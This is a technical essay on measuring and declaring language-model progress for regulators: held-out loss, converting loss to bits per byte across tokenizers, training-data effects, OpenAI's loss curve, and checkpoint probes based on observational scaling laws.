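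There is a good case for including code. Companies have plenty of private code, and loss on code tracks coding ability, which matters to anyone worried about AI speeding up its own development. It is a much weaker guide to other abilities. General web text covers more subjects, but it leaks into training data more easily and loss on it is less closely related to any one skill. A mixture gives a steadier overall picture. Ivanov found that losses on three mixtures, of web text, code and miscellaneous data, correlated strongly, though losses on individual datasets did not always correlate as strongly. A developer calculates the average for a mixture from the loss on each part, so it can report those losses too, and readers can then apply their own weights.

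Separate figures could also reveal changes in the training data. Magnusson and colleagues included text from 4chan and Gab, two sites with a lot of hate speech, to see how much of it models had been trained on. If a model's loss on virology papers fell much faster than its loss on other science, a regulator could ask whether the developer had added virology to the corpus. As with the chemical models, the lower loss would not show that the model had gained virology skills, and Magnusson and colleagues warn against that assumption.

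### How much text

A held-out set is a sample, so its average loss differs by chance from the average over all the text it represents. Suppose the losses on individual tokens have a standard deviation of 1.5. If tokens were independent draws, the standard error of the average over N tokens would be 1.5/√N. For a million tokens, that is 0.0015, so the true average would very probably lie within 0.003 of the measured one. The standard error would be 0.0047 for 100,000 tokens and 0.015 for 10,000.

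Magnusson and colleagues drew samples of different sizes from one corpus and found that the variance in results was inversely proportional to sample size. They chose a million tokens per source and 100,000 per domain to balance accuracy against the compute needed to run models.

The compute needed to measure loss should not limit a frontier developer. Running a model on text takes about two operations per parameter per token, a third of what training takes. A model with a trillion parameters would need about 2 × 10^18 operations to process a million tokens, one fifty-millionth of a training run of 10^26 operations. The supply of suitable text is a more serious limit. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI admits that its held-out set is small.

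The true error is also larger than the formula suggests, because tokens from the same document are not independent. If a file is written in an unusual style, the model finds most of it surprising. If a file opens with a standard licence, the model predicts hundreds of tokens in a row almost perfectly. A thousand tokens from one file therefore carry less information than a thousand tokens from a thousand files. Statisticians correct for this by calculating an effective sample size:

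effective N = N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of tokens taken from each document, and ρ is the correlation between the losses of two tokens in the same document. If a million tokens come from 1,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each, and ρ is only 0.05 (a value assumed for illustration), the effective sample is about 19,600 tokens. The standard error then rises about sevenfold, from 0.0015 to 0.011, which equals about half a year of OpenAI's progress at its pace before 2026.

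Taking shorter excerpts from more documents reduces the error. With 100 tokens from each of 10,000 documents, the same assumptions give an error of 0.0037. But short excerpts change what the test measures, because a model's predictions are poor at the start of a document and improve with more context. Magnusson and colleagues therefore fix the format as well as the text. They feed each document to the model separately, rather than joining several together, and split any document longer than the model's maximum input length. Two developers who used the same text but different formats could report different losses for equally good models.

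The difference between two models' losses on the same text can be measured more precisely than either loss alone, because a hard file raises both. Suppose this difference has a standard deviation of 0.6 from token to token, and the set has 100,000 tokens. The error of the average difference is 0.0019 if the tokens are independent, and about 0.014 if correlation between tokens raises it sevenfold. OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.15 between GPT-4 and its late-2026 model, so even a set this small would show that the fall was not chance.

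More text from the same source doesn't remove every error, however. A company's codebase follows one set of conventions and uses a limited number of libraries, so ten million tokens of it would give a very precise loss for that codebase but still leave a reader unsure about code written elsewhere.

### Models that learned from different text

Loss on even a large, clean, shared set can mislead when developers train on different data mixtures. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, studied how much of the progress in pretraining from 2019 to 2025 came from better data and how much from better models. They took a representative public training recipe and a public corpus from each year, and trained models on the combinations with up to 10^19 operations. They took it as obvious that they couldn't compare the models by loss on one fixed text, so they used ten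 mostly multiple-choice benchmarks, although these added noise.

At the largest scale, data improvements had cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and model improvements by a factor of 3.7. These runs were ten million times smaller than a 10^26 run, so the exact factors may not carry over to the frontier. But if data improvements are also the larger source of progress there, losses are hard to compare because of the same changes that contribute most to progress.

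Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, proposed a formula that links a model's losses on two different texts. As Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, restate it:

L_y ≈ K × (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

L_x and L_y are the model's losses on texts x and y. E_x and E_y are the lowest losses that models trained on a given corpus could reach on those texts, and K and κ are numbers that the researchers fit to the data. The gap between a model's loss and the lowest reachable loss on one text predicts the gap on the other. With a scaling law that predicts loss from compute, a developer can use the formula to forecast a model's loss on a new text from a compute budget.

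The formula also shows when two companies' trends are comparable. If κ is 1, a fall of 0.1 on text x always means a fall of K × 0.1 on text y, so a sevenfold speed-up on one text would be a sevenfold speed-up on the other. With any other κ, the ratio between the two falls changes as the model approaches the floor. Both floors, E_x and E_y, depend on the training corpus as well as the text, so a company that changes its training data between models may move to a different curve. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested the formula with only one architecture and a fixed training recipe, that of the open model OLMo, so their results don't show how much a different recipe would change the curve.

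In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured each model's loss on general text of the kind used for pretraining (validation loss) and its loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions (test loss). For each training setup, they collected between 200 and 800 checkpoints and plotted test loss against validation loss, which gave a curve. They then changed one part of the setup and trained again to see whether the new checkpoints fell on the same curve. If they formed a different curve, the change had altered the test loss that corresponds to a given validation loss.

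The study covered more than 6,000 checkpoints, some from models that the researchers trained and some from public ones. The validation text came from five public corpora, and the test questions from nine benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag. The researchers varied:

- the pretraining data, mainly FineWeb-Edu (web pages chosen for educational value), C4 (filtered web pages) and a version of The Pile (a varied collection) without its copyrighted parts;
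- the architecture, comparing transformers such as Llama with Mamba, which processes text in a very different way;
- the tokenizer, expressing loss in bits per byte to make the comparison fair;
- the model's size and the length of text it could take in at once, from 1,024 to 3,076 tokens;
- the settings of the training algorithm, such as the learning rate.

Only the pretraining data moved the curve substantially, and even removing duplicates from The Pile shifted it slightly. Changing the tokenizer or architecture made a small difference, and the other factors made almost none. The formula generally fitted well, but less so for models with high loss, most of which were from early in training.

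Their direct comparison of models with about 420 million parameters, after training on roughly 8 billion tokens, shows the size of the effect. The test column averages five of the benchmarks.

| Pretraining data | Architecture | Average validation loss | Average test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 |
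| The Pile | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |

A regulator comparing these six models by declared validation loss would rank those trained on The Pile first. But on the benchmark answers, the models trained on FineWeb-Edu are far ahead. The gap between architectures is at most 0.16, while that between FineWeb-Edu and the other two corpora is at least 0.64.

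The models trained on The Pile lead because of one of the five parts of the shared set, The Pile's own held-out text. Their loss there is 2.75, while the other models' is about 4. Averaged over the other four parts, the Mamba models' losses are 3.49 when trained on C4, 3.53 on FineWeb-Edu and 3.57 on The Pile. Excluding that one part reverses the order, moving the Pile model from first to last.

One family of public models did not fit the curves, perhaps because they use the same parameters to read tokens and to predict them, but the researchers did not test that explanation. They also cite a 2024 study in which the relationship between perplexity and accuracy was different for models that gained layers during training. Most of the models the researchers trained were very small by current standards, and they could not test every combination of data, tokenizer and architecture.

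Given this result, regulators may not need to know a developer's architecture or training settings to interpret the loss it declares, which is helpful because companies guard both closely. But regulators do need to know something about the training mixture, which is just as closely guarded. Two models trained on the same data to the same loss would probably have similar abilities, but frontier developers train on different data, so equal losses don't guarantee this.

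Arkil Patel reports a similar result from an attempt to rank a more varied pool of models on reasoning benchmarks without running the benchmarks. Loss recovered the true ranking poorly, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.36. Huang and colleagues, who matched the text to each area of ability, had found a much stronger correlation. Patel also reports a measure that gives some tokens more weight than others and uses, for example, the position of the expert's next token in the model's list of guesses. It reached 0.81, partly because its weights were first fitted on other tasks.

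A simpler statistic explains part of why training data matters so much. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, compared the words in a training corpus with the words in a benchmark, with no model involved. Their measure, unigram cross-entropy, is

UCE = −Σ Q(w) × log₂ P(w)

where Q(w) is the share of the benchmark's words that are the word w, and P(w) is that word's share of the training corpus. It is the average surprise, in bits, of a reader who knows only how common each word is in the corpus. If a word makes up 1% of the benchmark and 1% of the corpus, it adds 0.066 bits. If it makes up only 0.25% of the corpus, it adds 0.086. A lower total means that the two sets of words overlap more.

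Kim and colleagues trained models of 400 million, 1.33 billion and 3.36 billion parameters on samples of up to four corpora. On all ten benchmarks, corpora that overlapped more with the benchmark produced more accurate models. FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, which have better reputations, usually did best, but the older C4 beat both on HellaSwag, where it overlapped more. All the corpora contained nearly all the benchmark's words but differed in how often those words appeared.

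Corpora differ in many ways besides word counts, so the researchers also ran a controlled test. They ranked the documents within DCLM by how much each one improved the overlap with seven chosen benchmarks, then kept the top 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%. They trained a 1.34-billion-parameter model on 70 billion tokens from each selection and from the whole corpus. Accuracy on the seven benchmarks rose with each stricter selection, by about 14 percentage points for each bit the measure fell. Average accuracy on four other benchmarks showed no trend.

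A developer could improve its result on a public test set by choosing training documents that resemble the set without copying any of it, and a search for leaked text would find nothing wrong. Kim and colleagues studied benchmark scores, not loss on held-out text, but selecting documents this way should lower that loss too, since the model would see more text like the test. The same statistic might help a regulator. A developer could disclose the word counts of its corpus, which reveal much less than the corpus itself, and an auditor could check whether the overlap with the held-out set had grown since the last declaration. Nobody has yet tested whether correcting for this overlap would make losses from different developers comparable.

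### Ord's objection to OpenAI's curve

The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that the shape of OpenAI's published curve may be partly an artifact of how OpenAI measured loss. According to Ivanov's summary of the criticism, OpenAI measured loss on code, and recent models have trained with more focus on code. If the share of code in the training mixture rose, loss on code would fall faster than loss on other text, and the sudden bend in the curve in early 2026 would exaggerate the general improvement.

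A change in the training mixture could quite possibly lower loss by 0.15, the difference between GPT-4 and OpenAI's late-2026 model. In the comparison by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, changing the corpus from C4 to The Pile lowered a small Llama model's loss on The Pile's text by 1.30, nearly nine times as much. Switching corpora is a far more drastic change than adding code to a mixture that already had plenty, so this result shows only that mixture effects can be large. Raschka, who welcomed OpenAI's curve as evidence that pretraining is still improving, also expects some of the gains to come from working out how much code to put in the mixture.

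Mowshowitz doubts that the curve's shape is an artifact but accepts that it could be. Ivanov replies that, across 19 open-weight reasoning models, the relation between loss, release date and ability was much the same whether loss was measured on code, web text or miscellaneous data. This evidence is useful but not conclusive. The models ranged from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and larger models predict every kind of text better, so the losses would correlate strongly even if the training data of newer models had also shifted toward code. The models also came from other developers, whose data mixtures may have changed at different times.

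Another explanation is that the bend is real. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. OpenAI's Greg Brockman described the model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw's explanation is that OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated research, and then used its spare compute for one or more larger runs. gw is not certain of this, but thinks it should be preferred unless another explanation proves better. It fits the date of the bend well. It is also compatible with Ord's objection, because two years of research could easily include a better mixture with more code.

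How much the objection matters depends on what the reader uses the curve for. A model that trained on more code and predicts code better has improved at code. The extra code is one cause of progress and belongs in the measurement if the reader is tracking how soon AI could take over software development, but it distorts the curve as a measure of general ability. OpenAI could separate improvement at code from general improvement by also measuring the same 13 models on recent web text and scientific papers. If those losses also began to fall much faster in early 2026, extra code could not be the main explanation.

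## Converting loss between tokenizers

Two developers' losses on the same file can't be compared directly if their tokenizers split it into different numbers of tokens, because loss is an average per token. Readers can easily convert each loss to bits per byte if the developer reports how many tokens and bytes the file contains.

### Why loss per token depends on the tokenizer

A tokenizer's vocabulary is a numbered list of byte sequences. In GPT-5's tokenizer, for example, the word "the" with a space before it is number 290 (Pickled ML, *Finding Optimal Tokenizers*, 2026). Developers fix the vocabulary before training, and usually look for one that encodes a sample of text in as few tokens as possible. A larger vocabulary has room for more long entries, so it needs fewer tokens for the same text. In *Beyond Text Compression* (2025), Lotz, Lopes and colleagues compared six published tokenizers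 with vocabularies of 32,000 to 256,000 entries.

A longer token is harder to predict because the model has to get more of the text right in one guess. Suppose one tokenizer has a single token for "Queue" and another splits it into "Q", "ue" and "ue". Two equally good models, one with each tokenizer, both give the word a probability of 0.2. The first model makes one prediction, with a loss of 1.61. The second might give the three pieces probabilities of 0.25, 0.8 and 1, which multiply to 0.2. Its losses are 1.39, 0.22 and 0, which also add up to 1.61 but average 0.54. Its reported loss would be a third of the first model's, although it predicts the word no better.

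The total loss on a text is therefore comparable between the two models, but the average loss per token is not. To get a comparable average, the reader has to divide the total by something that doesn't depend on the tokenizer, such as the length of the text in bytes.

### Bits per byte

A byte is the basic unit of computer storage. In UTF-8, the standard way of storing text, an unaccented English letter takes one byte. The conversion is

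bits per byte = (loss / ln 2) × (tokens / bytes)

Dividing a loss in nats per token by ln 2 (about 0.693) gives bits per token, and multiplying that by the number of tokens per byte gives bits per byte. The table shows this calculation for two hypothetical models evaluated on the same text.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per token | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Bits per token | 1.298 | 1.371 |
| Bytes per token | 4.0 | 4.4 |
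| Bits per byte | 0.325 | 0.311 |
| Compressed size of a million bytes | 40,600 bytes | 38,900 bytes |

Model B is the better predictor, although its loss per token is higher. The two models would tie if model B's loss rose to 0.99.

The number of bytes per token has to be measured on the held-out text. A developer might quote 4.4 because that is its tokenizer's average on English prose. If the tokenizer averages only 3.6 on the code in the held-out set, model B's true loss is 0.381 bits per byte, and model A has the lower loss. Readers also need to know the base of the logarithm, because anyone who mistook model A's 0.90 nats per token for bits would calculate 0.225 bits per byte instead of 0.325.

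Some researchers, including Huang and colleagues, use bits per character instead of bits per byte. The two units are the same for plain English, but they differ for other scripts because a Russian letter takes two bytes in UTF-8 and most Chinese characters take three. A model that needs 3 bits for each three-byte Chinese character needs 1 bit per byte. Bits per byte is still useful for comparing two models on the same Chinese text, but a model with a lower figure on Chinese than on English doesn't necessarily predict Chinese better.

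### How much the conversion matters in practice

Taylor and McCoy measured the effect on public models with a method they call the Weighted Perplexity Benchmark. They count 19 models in their abstract but list 18 in their results, from five families: Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mixtral and DeepSeek. They tested each model on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Llama 3's tokenizer split the text into 288,768 tokens, and Mixtral's split it into 328,704, or 13.8% more.

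Taylor and McCoy did not convert to bytes. They took Llama 3's token count as the reference and worked out what each model's perplexity would be if its total loss were spread over that many tokens:

normalized perplexity = perplexity ^ (model's own tokens / reference tokens)

This ranks models in the same order as bits per byte, because both divide the total loss by a number that is the same for every model.

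The largest change was for Mixtral 8x7B, whose perplexity rose by 21.6%, from 4.10 to 4.99. The larger Mixtral 8x22B uses the same tokenizer, but its perplexity rose by only 16.3%. The correction raises loss by 13.8% for both models, but it raises perplexity by a smaller percentage when perplexity is lower. A correction of that size would raise a loss of 0.90, which is typical on OpenAI's code, to 1.02. OpenAI's whole improvement from GPT-4 to its late-2026 model is only slightly larger than that increase.

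Four pairs of models swapped places in the ranking:

| Model | Tokens | Perplexity | Normalized perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 328,704 | 4.10 | 4.99 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 294,912 | 4.74 | 4.90 |
| Qwen 3 30B-A3B | 299,008 | 6.26 | 6.68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 288,768 | 6.40 | 6.40 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 299,008 | 8.42 | 9.09 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 288,252 | 8.84 | 8.81 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 299,008 | 9.80 | 10.63 |
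| Llama 3.2 1B | 288,768 | 10.20 | 10.20 |

All four pairs were already close, and the rest of the order stayed the same. But frontier models are often close too, so a regulator comparing them could easily get the order wrong.

Taylor and McCoy also plotted normalized perplexity against model size for the 13 models that use all their parameters on every token. The points lay near a line on which ten times the parameters roughly halves the perplexity (R² = 0.943, where 1 would be a perfect fit). The same models' unadjusted perplexities fit a line slightly better, at about 0.96, so the close fit doesn't show that normalizing makes the families comparable. The case for converting rests on the arithmetic, which doesn't depend on the fit. Taylor and McCoy used only one dataset, in English, and say the method still needs testing on others.

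Anthropic and OpenAI may differ by more than these public models do. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose Anthropic's tokenizer produces 20% more tokens on the same code. A model with a loss of 0.84 per OpenAI token would then have a loss of 0.70 per Anthropic token. Under a common limit of 0.70 per token, Anthropic would have to stop at this model, while OpenAI could train a considerably better one. A limit in bits per byte would be equally strict for both companies. Ivanov made a similar correction before relating the losses of open-weight models to their ability.

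### Why the usual figure is an upper bound

Bits per byte still slightly overstates how badly a model predicts text, because several token sequences can spell the same text and the usual loss counts the probability of only the one that the tokenizer outputs. Pickled ML's example is "Queue", which a tokenizer could split into "Q", "ue" and "ue" or into "Qu", "e" and "ue". A tokenizer normally outputs only one of these, but the probability that the model gives to the word is the sum over every possible split.

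If the model gives 0.2 to the tokenizer's own version and 0.01 to the other, the word's true probability is 0.21 and its loss is 1.56, not the 1.61 the developer would report. Other versions can only add probability, so the reported loss is an upper bound on the true one. A regulator can conclude that the model predicts the text at least as well as the declared loss indicates.

Adding up the probabilities of all possible tokenizations one by one is infeasible for a long text. If the vocabulary contained every possible piece, a five-letter word could be cut in 16 ways, and every extra letter would double the number. Taylor and McCoy mention a 2021 proposal by Cao and Rimell to sum over possible tokenizations, but note that it takes a lot of extra computation. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (Tim Vieira and colleagues, 2024) gives exact and approximate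 algorithms for converting a token-level model into a character-level one. Vieira and colleagues tested the algorithms on four public models and found that the converted models compressed text significantly better, in bits per byte.

The gap is probably small for most frontier models. During training, a model normally sees only the tokenizer's own way of splitting each word, so it learns to give other splits little probability. The bias is in the same direction for all models, so much of it should cancel when a reader compares two of them. It won't cancel if only one of them was trained on several tokenizations of the same text, since that model would spread its probability more widely and look worse than it is. Readers would want to know about this practice when comparing models whose losses differ by a hundredth or two.

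### Details that change the figure

Developers often insert special tokens into their data, such as a marker at the end of each document. These markers correspond to no bytes in the original text, and they are hard to predict. If a model has a loss of 0.90 on ordinary tokens and 5 on end markers, counting the markers raises its average loss on documents of 100 ordinary tokens from 0.90 to 0.94. That difference is as large as nearly two years of OpenAI's progress at its pace before 2026.

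Yuan, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Information Capacity*, left out the first token of each document because most models can only predict a token when at least one other comes before it. A developer that does the same should also leave that token's bytes out of the byte count. Models' lists of possible next tokens are slightly longer than their vocabularies, because developers leave room for later additions. Yuan and colleagues removed the unused entries before calculating probabilities. The number format used to store the parameters seems to matter much less. When Taylor and McCoy switched Llama 4 Scout from 8-bit to 16-bit numbers, its loss changed by only 0.001.

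Whitespace matters most for code, which contains long runs of spaces for indentation. If a tokenizer replaces tabs with spaces or drops spaces at the ends of lines, its model has easier text to predict. Researchers can test for this by checking whether decoding the tokens gives back the original file byte for byte.

Context length is a less obvious source of error. Developers usually set the context limit in tokens, and 1,024 tokens is about 4,100 bytes for model A and 4,500 for model B. Model B would then have more context, which lowers its loss. Yuan and colleagues cut every sample at 1,024 tokens, so models with longer tokens read more of each document. Something similar probably happened in the Weighted Perplexity Benchmark. All but one of its token counts are exact multiples of 512, which suggests that the software fed each model the text in blocks of 512 tokens and dropped the remainder.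 Setting the limit in bytes would avoid the problem.

### Whether the tokenizer affects ability

If a better tokenizer made a model much more capable, a reader might want to see that effect in the declared figure, not just correct for it. Lotz and colleagues, most of them at Apple, tested whether it does by training models that differed only in their tokenizers. The models had about 350 million or 2.7 billion parameters, and all were trained on the same 100 billion tokens of mostly English web text.

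On English tasks the tokenizer made almost no difference. At the larger size, average scores on four reasoning tests ranged from 54.7 to 56.3 across the six tokenizers, and scores on two knowledge tests ranged from 30.0 to 31.5. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also found that tokenizers had a small effect.

The results for translation were different. The researchers trained the models further on translation between English and Czech, German, Russian and Chinese, then scored them with a measure on which lower is better. A small model with the tokenizer of Aya 23, which covers 23 languages, scored 8.7, while a large model with GPT-2's tokenizer, made mainly for English, scored 9.6. The comparison slightly favors Aya's tokenizer, because its much larger vocabulary gives the "350-million" model 566 million parameters, compared with 356 million when the same model uses GPT-2's tokenizer. Even so,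 the large model had nearly five times as many parameters as the small one.

Bits per byte is a sensible measure for both results. On English text, it removes a difference that has little to do with ability. On Chinese or Russian text, a model with an unsuitable tokenizer should both translate worse and have a higher loss in bits per byte, which the reported figure will reflect if the held-out set includes those languages.

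Yuan and colleagues, at the research institute of China Telecom, went further and included the tokenizer's efficiency in their measure, "information capacity". This is the number of bits that a model saves per token when it compresses text, less a fixed amount, divided by the logarithm of the operations it needs per token. Models score highly if they compress text well for the computation they use. The team tested 52 open models on five datasets, which covered mixed text, English PDFs, educational web pages in English and in Chinese, and code.

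The ranking depended heavily on the text. Llama 3 came third of 11 model series on both English datasets and second on code, but last on Chinese. DeepSeek-V3.1 was first or second on everything except code, where it was eighth. Models of different sizes within a series scored about the same, partly because the researchers chose the fixed amount to make them agree.

Information capacity would be a poor replacement for bits per byte in a declaration. It counts savings per token, so longer tokens raise the score even if the model predicts no better. On mixed text, the metric subtracts 24 bits from the savings on each token. Model A uses 1.3 bits for a token that originally took 32, which leaves 6.7. Model B uses 1.4 bits for a token that originally took 35.2, which leaves 9.8. If both use the same compute per token, B scores 47% higher, although it compresses the text only 4% better. This suits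 a buyer who pays per token, but a regulator wants to know how well the model predicts.

*Scaling Laws with Vocabulary* (Tao et al., 2024) offers another alternative, unigram-normalized loss, which is the model's loss minus the loss of a baseline that predicts each token only from its frequency in the training data. The subtraction removes much of the penalty for a large vocabulary, because the baseline also predicts rare long tokens poorly. But it requires the token counts of the training corpus, which developers guard, and the result is still measured per token. Tao and colleagues concluded that larger models do best with larger vocabularies, so a company that scales up its models has a reason to change tokenizers. Loss per token may then not be a fair comparison even between one company's own models.

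### Whether OpenAI's curve mixes tokenizers

Don't Worry About the Vase reports an unattributed concern that OpenAI's loss curve might not correct for a change of tokenizer. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used cl100k, which has about 100,000 entries, and GPT-4o moved to o200k, which has about 200,000. OpenAI tested every model on the same code, but the number of tokens in that code depends on the tokenizer.

If OpenAI made no correction, the curve probably understates the progress since GPT-4. A larger vocabulary usually means fewer tokens and a higher loss per token. Suppose o200k splits OpenAI's code into 5% fewer tokens than GPT-4's tokenizer does. GPT-4's loss of 0.91 would then be 0.96 per o200k token, and the improvement to 0.76 would be 0.20 instead of 0.15.

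The flat part of the curve would change most. Mowshowitz reads the small difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 as a sign that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning models. A hidden pretraining improvement of 0.05 would weaken that conclusion. It would also steepen the earlier trend, making the speed-up that Cotra and Denain found in 2026 roughly fourfold instead of sevenfold.

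The opposite error, mistaking a later change of tokenizer for a speed-up, is much less likely. If prediction did not improve, a tokenizer would have to produce 20% more tokens to lower the loss from 0.91 to 0.76, which is more than the widest gap in the Weighted Perplexity Benchmark. A switch would also lower the loss only once, but OpenAI's loss has kept falling from one 2026 model to the next.

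OpenAI could settle the question by stating which tokenizer each of the 13 models used, whether each loss is per token of that model's own tokenizer or of a common one, and how many tokens each tokenizer produces from the held-out code. If it also gave the size of the code in bytes, anyone could convert the whole curve. None of this would reveal the code. Until OpenAI does this, outsiders can only estimate the correction. They can run both tokenizers, which OpenAI has published, on public code in the same programming languages, but the ratio of token counts may be different on OpenAI's own code.

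### What a declaration needs for the conversion

To let others convert its loss, a developer needs to declare the following, here with invented entries for model B.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Loss per token, with the base of the logarithm | 0.95, natural logarithm |
| Tokens scored | 2,500,000 |
| Bytes scored, in UTF-8 | 11,000,000 |
| Tokenizer and vocabulary size | Version 3, 200,000 entries |
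| Whether decoding restores the text exactly | Yes |
| Tokens left out or added | First token of each document left out; no end markers |
| Most text the model can see at once, in bytes | 8,192 |
| Whether training used more than one way of cutting the same text | No |

The first three fields are enough to calculate 0.311 bits per byte, and the others show whether another developer's figure is comparable. If the held-out set mixes languages or includes code, the developer should give the loss, tokens and bytes for each part, because the number of bytes per token can vary widely between them. A developer that declares a series of models should also repeat the token count for every model, even if the text is unchanged, so that a change of tokenizer isn't mistaken for a change in ability.

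## Reporting results from checkpoints during training

Checkpoint probes, small tests run on saved copies of a model, can begin long before training ends. A developer might run them and report the scores as training passes 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 operations. The tests stay the same throughout the run and across developers.

On the 25,000-chip cluster described at the start, a run would pass 10^24 operations on its second day and 10^25 on its twelfth, and reach 10^26 after nearly four months. If the scores at 10^25 were far higher than expected, a regulator would have about 15 weeks to ask questions before the run ended.

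Reporting scores from several checkpoints also lets readers extrapolate. Suppose the average probe score is 30% at 10^24 FLOP and 42% at 10^25 FLOP. If every tenfold increase in compute adds 12 points, the finished model will score 54% at 10^26 FLOP. A reader who saw only the final score couldn't tell whether ten times more compute would add another 12 points or almost nothing.

The scores are also harder to falsify because they must be consistent with one another. A developer that wanted its finished model to look weak would have to understate the earlier scores too, before it knew how the run would turn out, or explain why progress had stopped. An inspector with access to the saved checkpoints could also rerun the probes.

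Tenfold steps in training compute are too wide on their own because the last one covers 90% of the run. Adding checkpoints at 3 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^25 gives the regulator another result on about day 35, and the extra tests cost almost nothing.

### Many benchmarks, few dimensions

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) used about 100 public models to study whether a few probes can stand in for the many things a model can do. Researchers usually build a scaling law by training one family of models at several sizes, which is expensive, and the resulting curve holds only for that family's recipe. Ruan and colleagues used only existing models. Their main analysis covered 77 base models from 21 families, such as the three sizes of Llama 2, and eight benchmarks: MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag, WinoGrande, GSM8K, HumanEval (programming),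 TruthfulQA (truthfulness) and XWinograd (reasoning in several languages).

They then used principal component analysis to look for a few weighted combinations of the eight scores that would account for most of the differences between models. The first, roughly an average of all eight, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together accounted for about 97%. The second gave most weight to mathematics and code, and the third mainly reflected programming.

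From this they built a law with two steps:

S = θ × log(C) + ν

score on a harder task = σ(β · S + α)

S is the model's position on the three dimensions, and C is its training compute. θ and ν depend on the model's family and describe how efficiently the family turns compute into ability. β and α depend on the task and are the same for every family. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) keeps the predicted score between 0 and 1. In the families whose compute was public, position on the main dimension rose nearly linearly with the logarithm of compute (R² above 0.9).

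In a simplified example with one dimension, suppose family A has S = log₁₀(C) − 22 and family B has S = log₁₀(C) − 21.3. At 10^24 operations, S is 2.0 for A and 2.7 for B. A needs 10^24.7 operations, about five times as many, to reach 2.7. With A at 10^24.7 operations and B at 10^24, the law predicts the same score for both families on every harder task.

Ruan and colleagues use this to convert any model's ability into the number of training operations a Llama 2 model would have needed to match it. This conversion would work well in a declaration. If a developer declares 10^25 operations and its model's probe scores correspond to 5 × 10^25 Llama 2 operations, the training was five times as efficient as Llama 2's.

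To test the law, they fitted it to the 47 models with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 model (8.4 × 10^22 operations) and predicted the scores of the other 30. They chose four BIG-Bench tasks on which earlier researchers had seen abilities appear suddenly: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. The arithmetic tasks were too easy to predict at first, so for those they fitted the law only to models with at most a quarter of that compute and removed GSM8K from the inputs. Predictions from the three dimensions had much smaller errors than predictions from compute. In May 2024 they published forecasts for future models. In September they checked these against 20 new models, including the largest Llama 3.1, and the forecasts held up.

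Ruan and colleagues' result on agents, which are models that carry out a task over many rounds of action, matters most to a regulator. On two collections of agent tasks, they held out the top tenth of the models, which were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and GPT-4 on AgentBoard. A law fitted to the weaker models predicted the held-out scores accurately, even though the best of the weaker models was more than 10% behind. HumanEval had a large weight in both predictions, while MMLU also mattered for AgentBench and GSM8K for AgentBoard.

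The three successful predictions are encouraging, but nobody has shown that short tests predict performance equally well on software tasks that would take a skilled person a day. Agents in 2026 often finish such tasks. The study also used only light prompting and left out fine-tuning and heavy computation at answer time, two of the main ways developers now improve their models. Ruan and colleagues add that they did not account for leaked benchmark questions or for differences in efficiency between models in the same family.

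### Later versions of the idea

*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) keeps the hidden abilities but allows more differences between model families. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) describes two other follow-ups. One fills in missing benchmark scores from the scores of similar models, and the other predicts a model's scores across families if smaller models from its own family are available. A frontier developer may never release smaller models from the same recipe, so earlier checkpoints might serve as an imperfect substitute.

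Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimate the near-best score achieved with a given amount of pretraining compute. They took about 5,000 existing results and evaluated another 2,000 models, released between 2022 and 2026, on six benchmarks. For each benchmark, they fitted an S-shaped curve that follows the near-top scores at each level of compute. A declared checkpoint far above the curve would suggest a new method or leaked benchmark questions, and either would justify a closer look. The curve's rise from year to year would also show how fast a compute threshold is becoming outdated.

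Zhang and colleagues also recovered nearly the same curve by testing only a carefully chosen subset of models, using about 20% of the evaluation budget, and 5% on some tasks. Ruan and colleagues similarly found that 12 well-chosen models did almost as well as all 47.

### Choosing the probes

If three dimensions account for nearly all the differences on eight benchmarks, a reader would learn very little from twenty more benchmarks of the same kind. One good test of each dimension would be better. A programming test should come first, because HumanEval contributed so much to the agent predictions.

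*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar grouping from different data. To choose benchmarks for guiding the training of its open models, the Allen Institute for AI collected 23,000 scores from 70 open-weight models and grouped the benchmarks that ranked the models similarly. After some adjustments by hand, it had six groups: multiple-choice science questions, other multiple-choice questions, questions that need a written answer, mathematics, code, and filling gaps in code. One benchmark from each group would be a sensible starting set.

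Neither analysis could find an ability that no existing benchmark measures. If no benchmark tests whether models can plan a laboratory procedure, that skill will not appear as a dimension, however much it varies. A regulator concerned about a particular danger needs a separate test for it.

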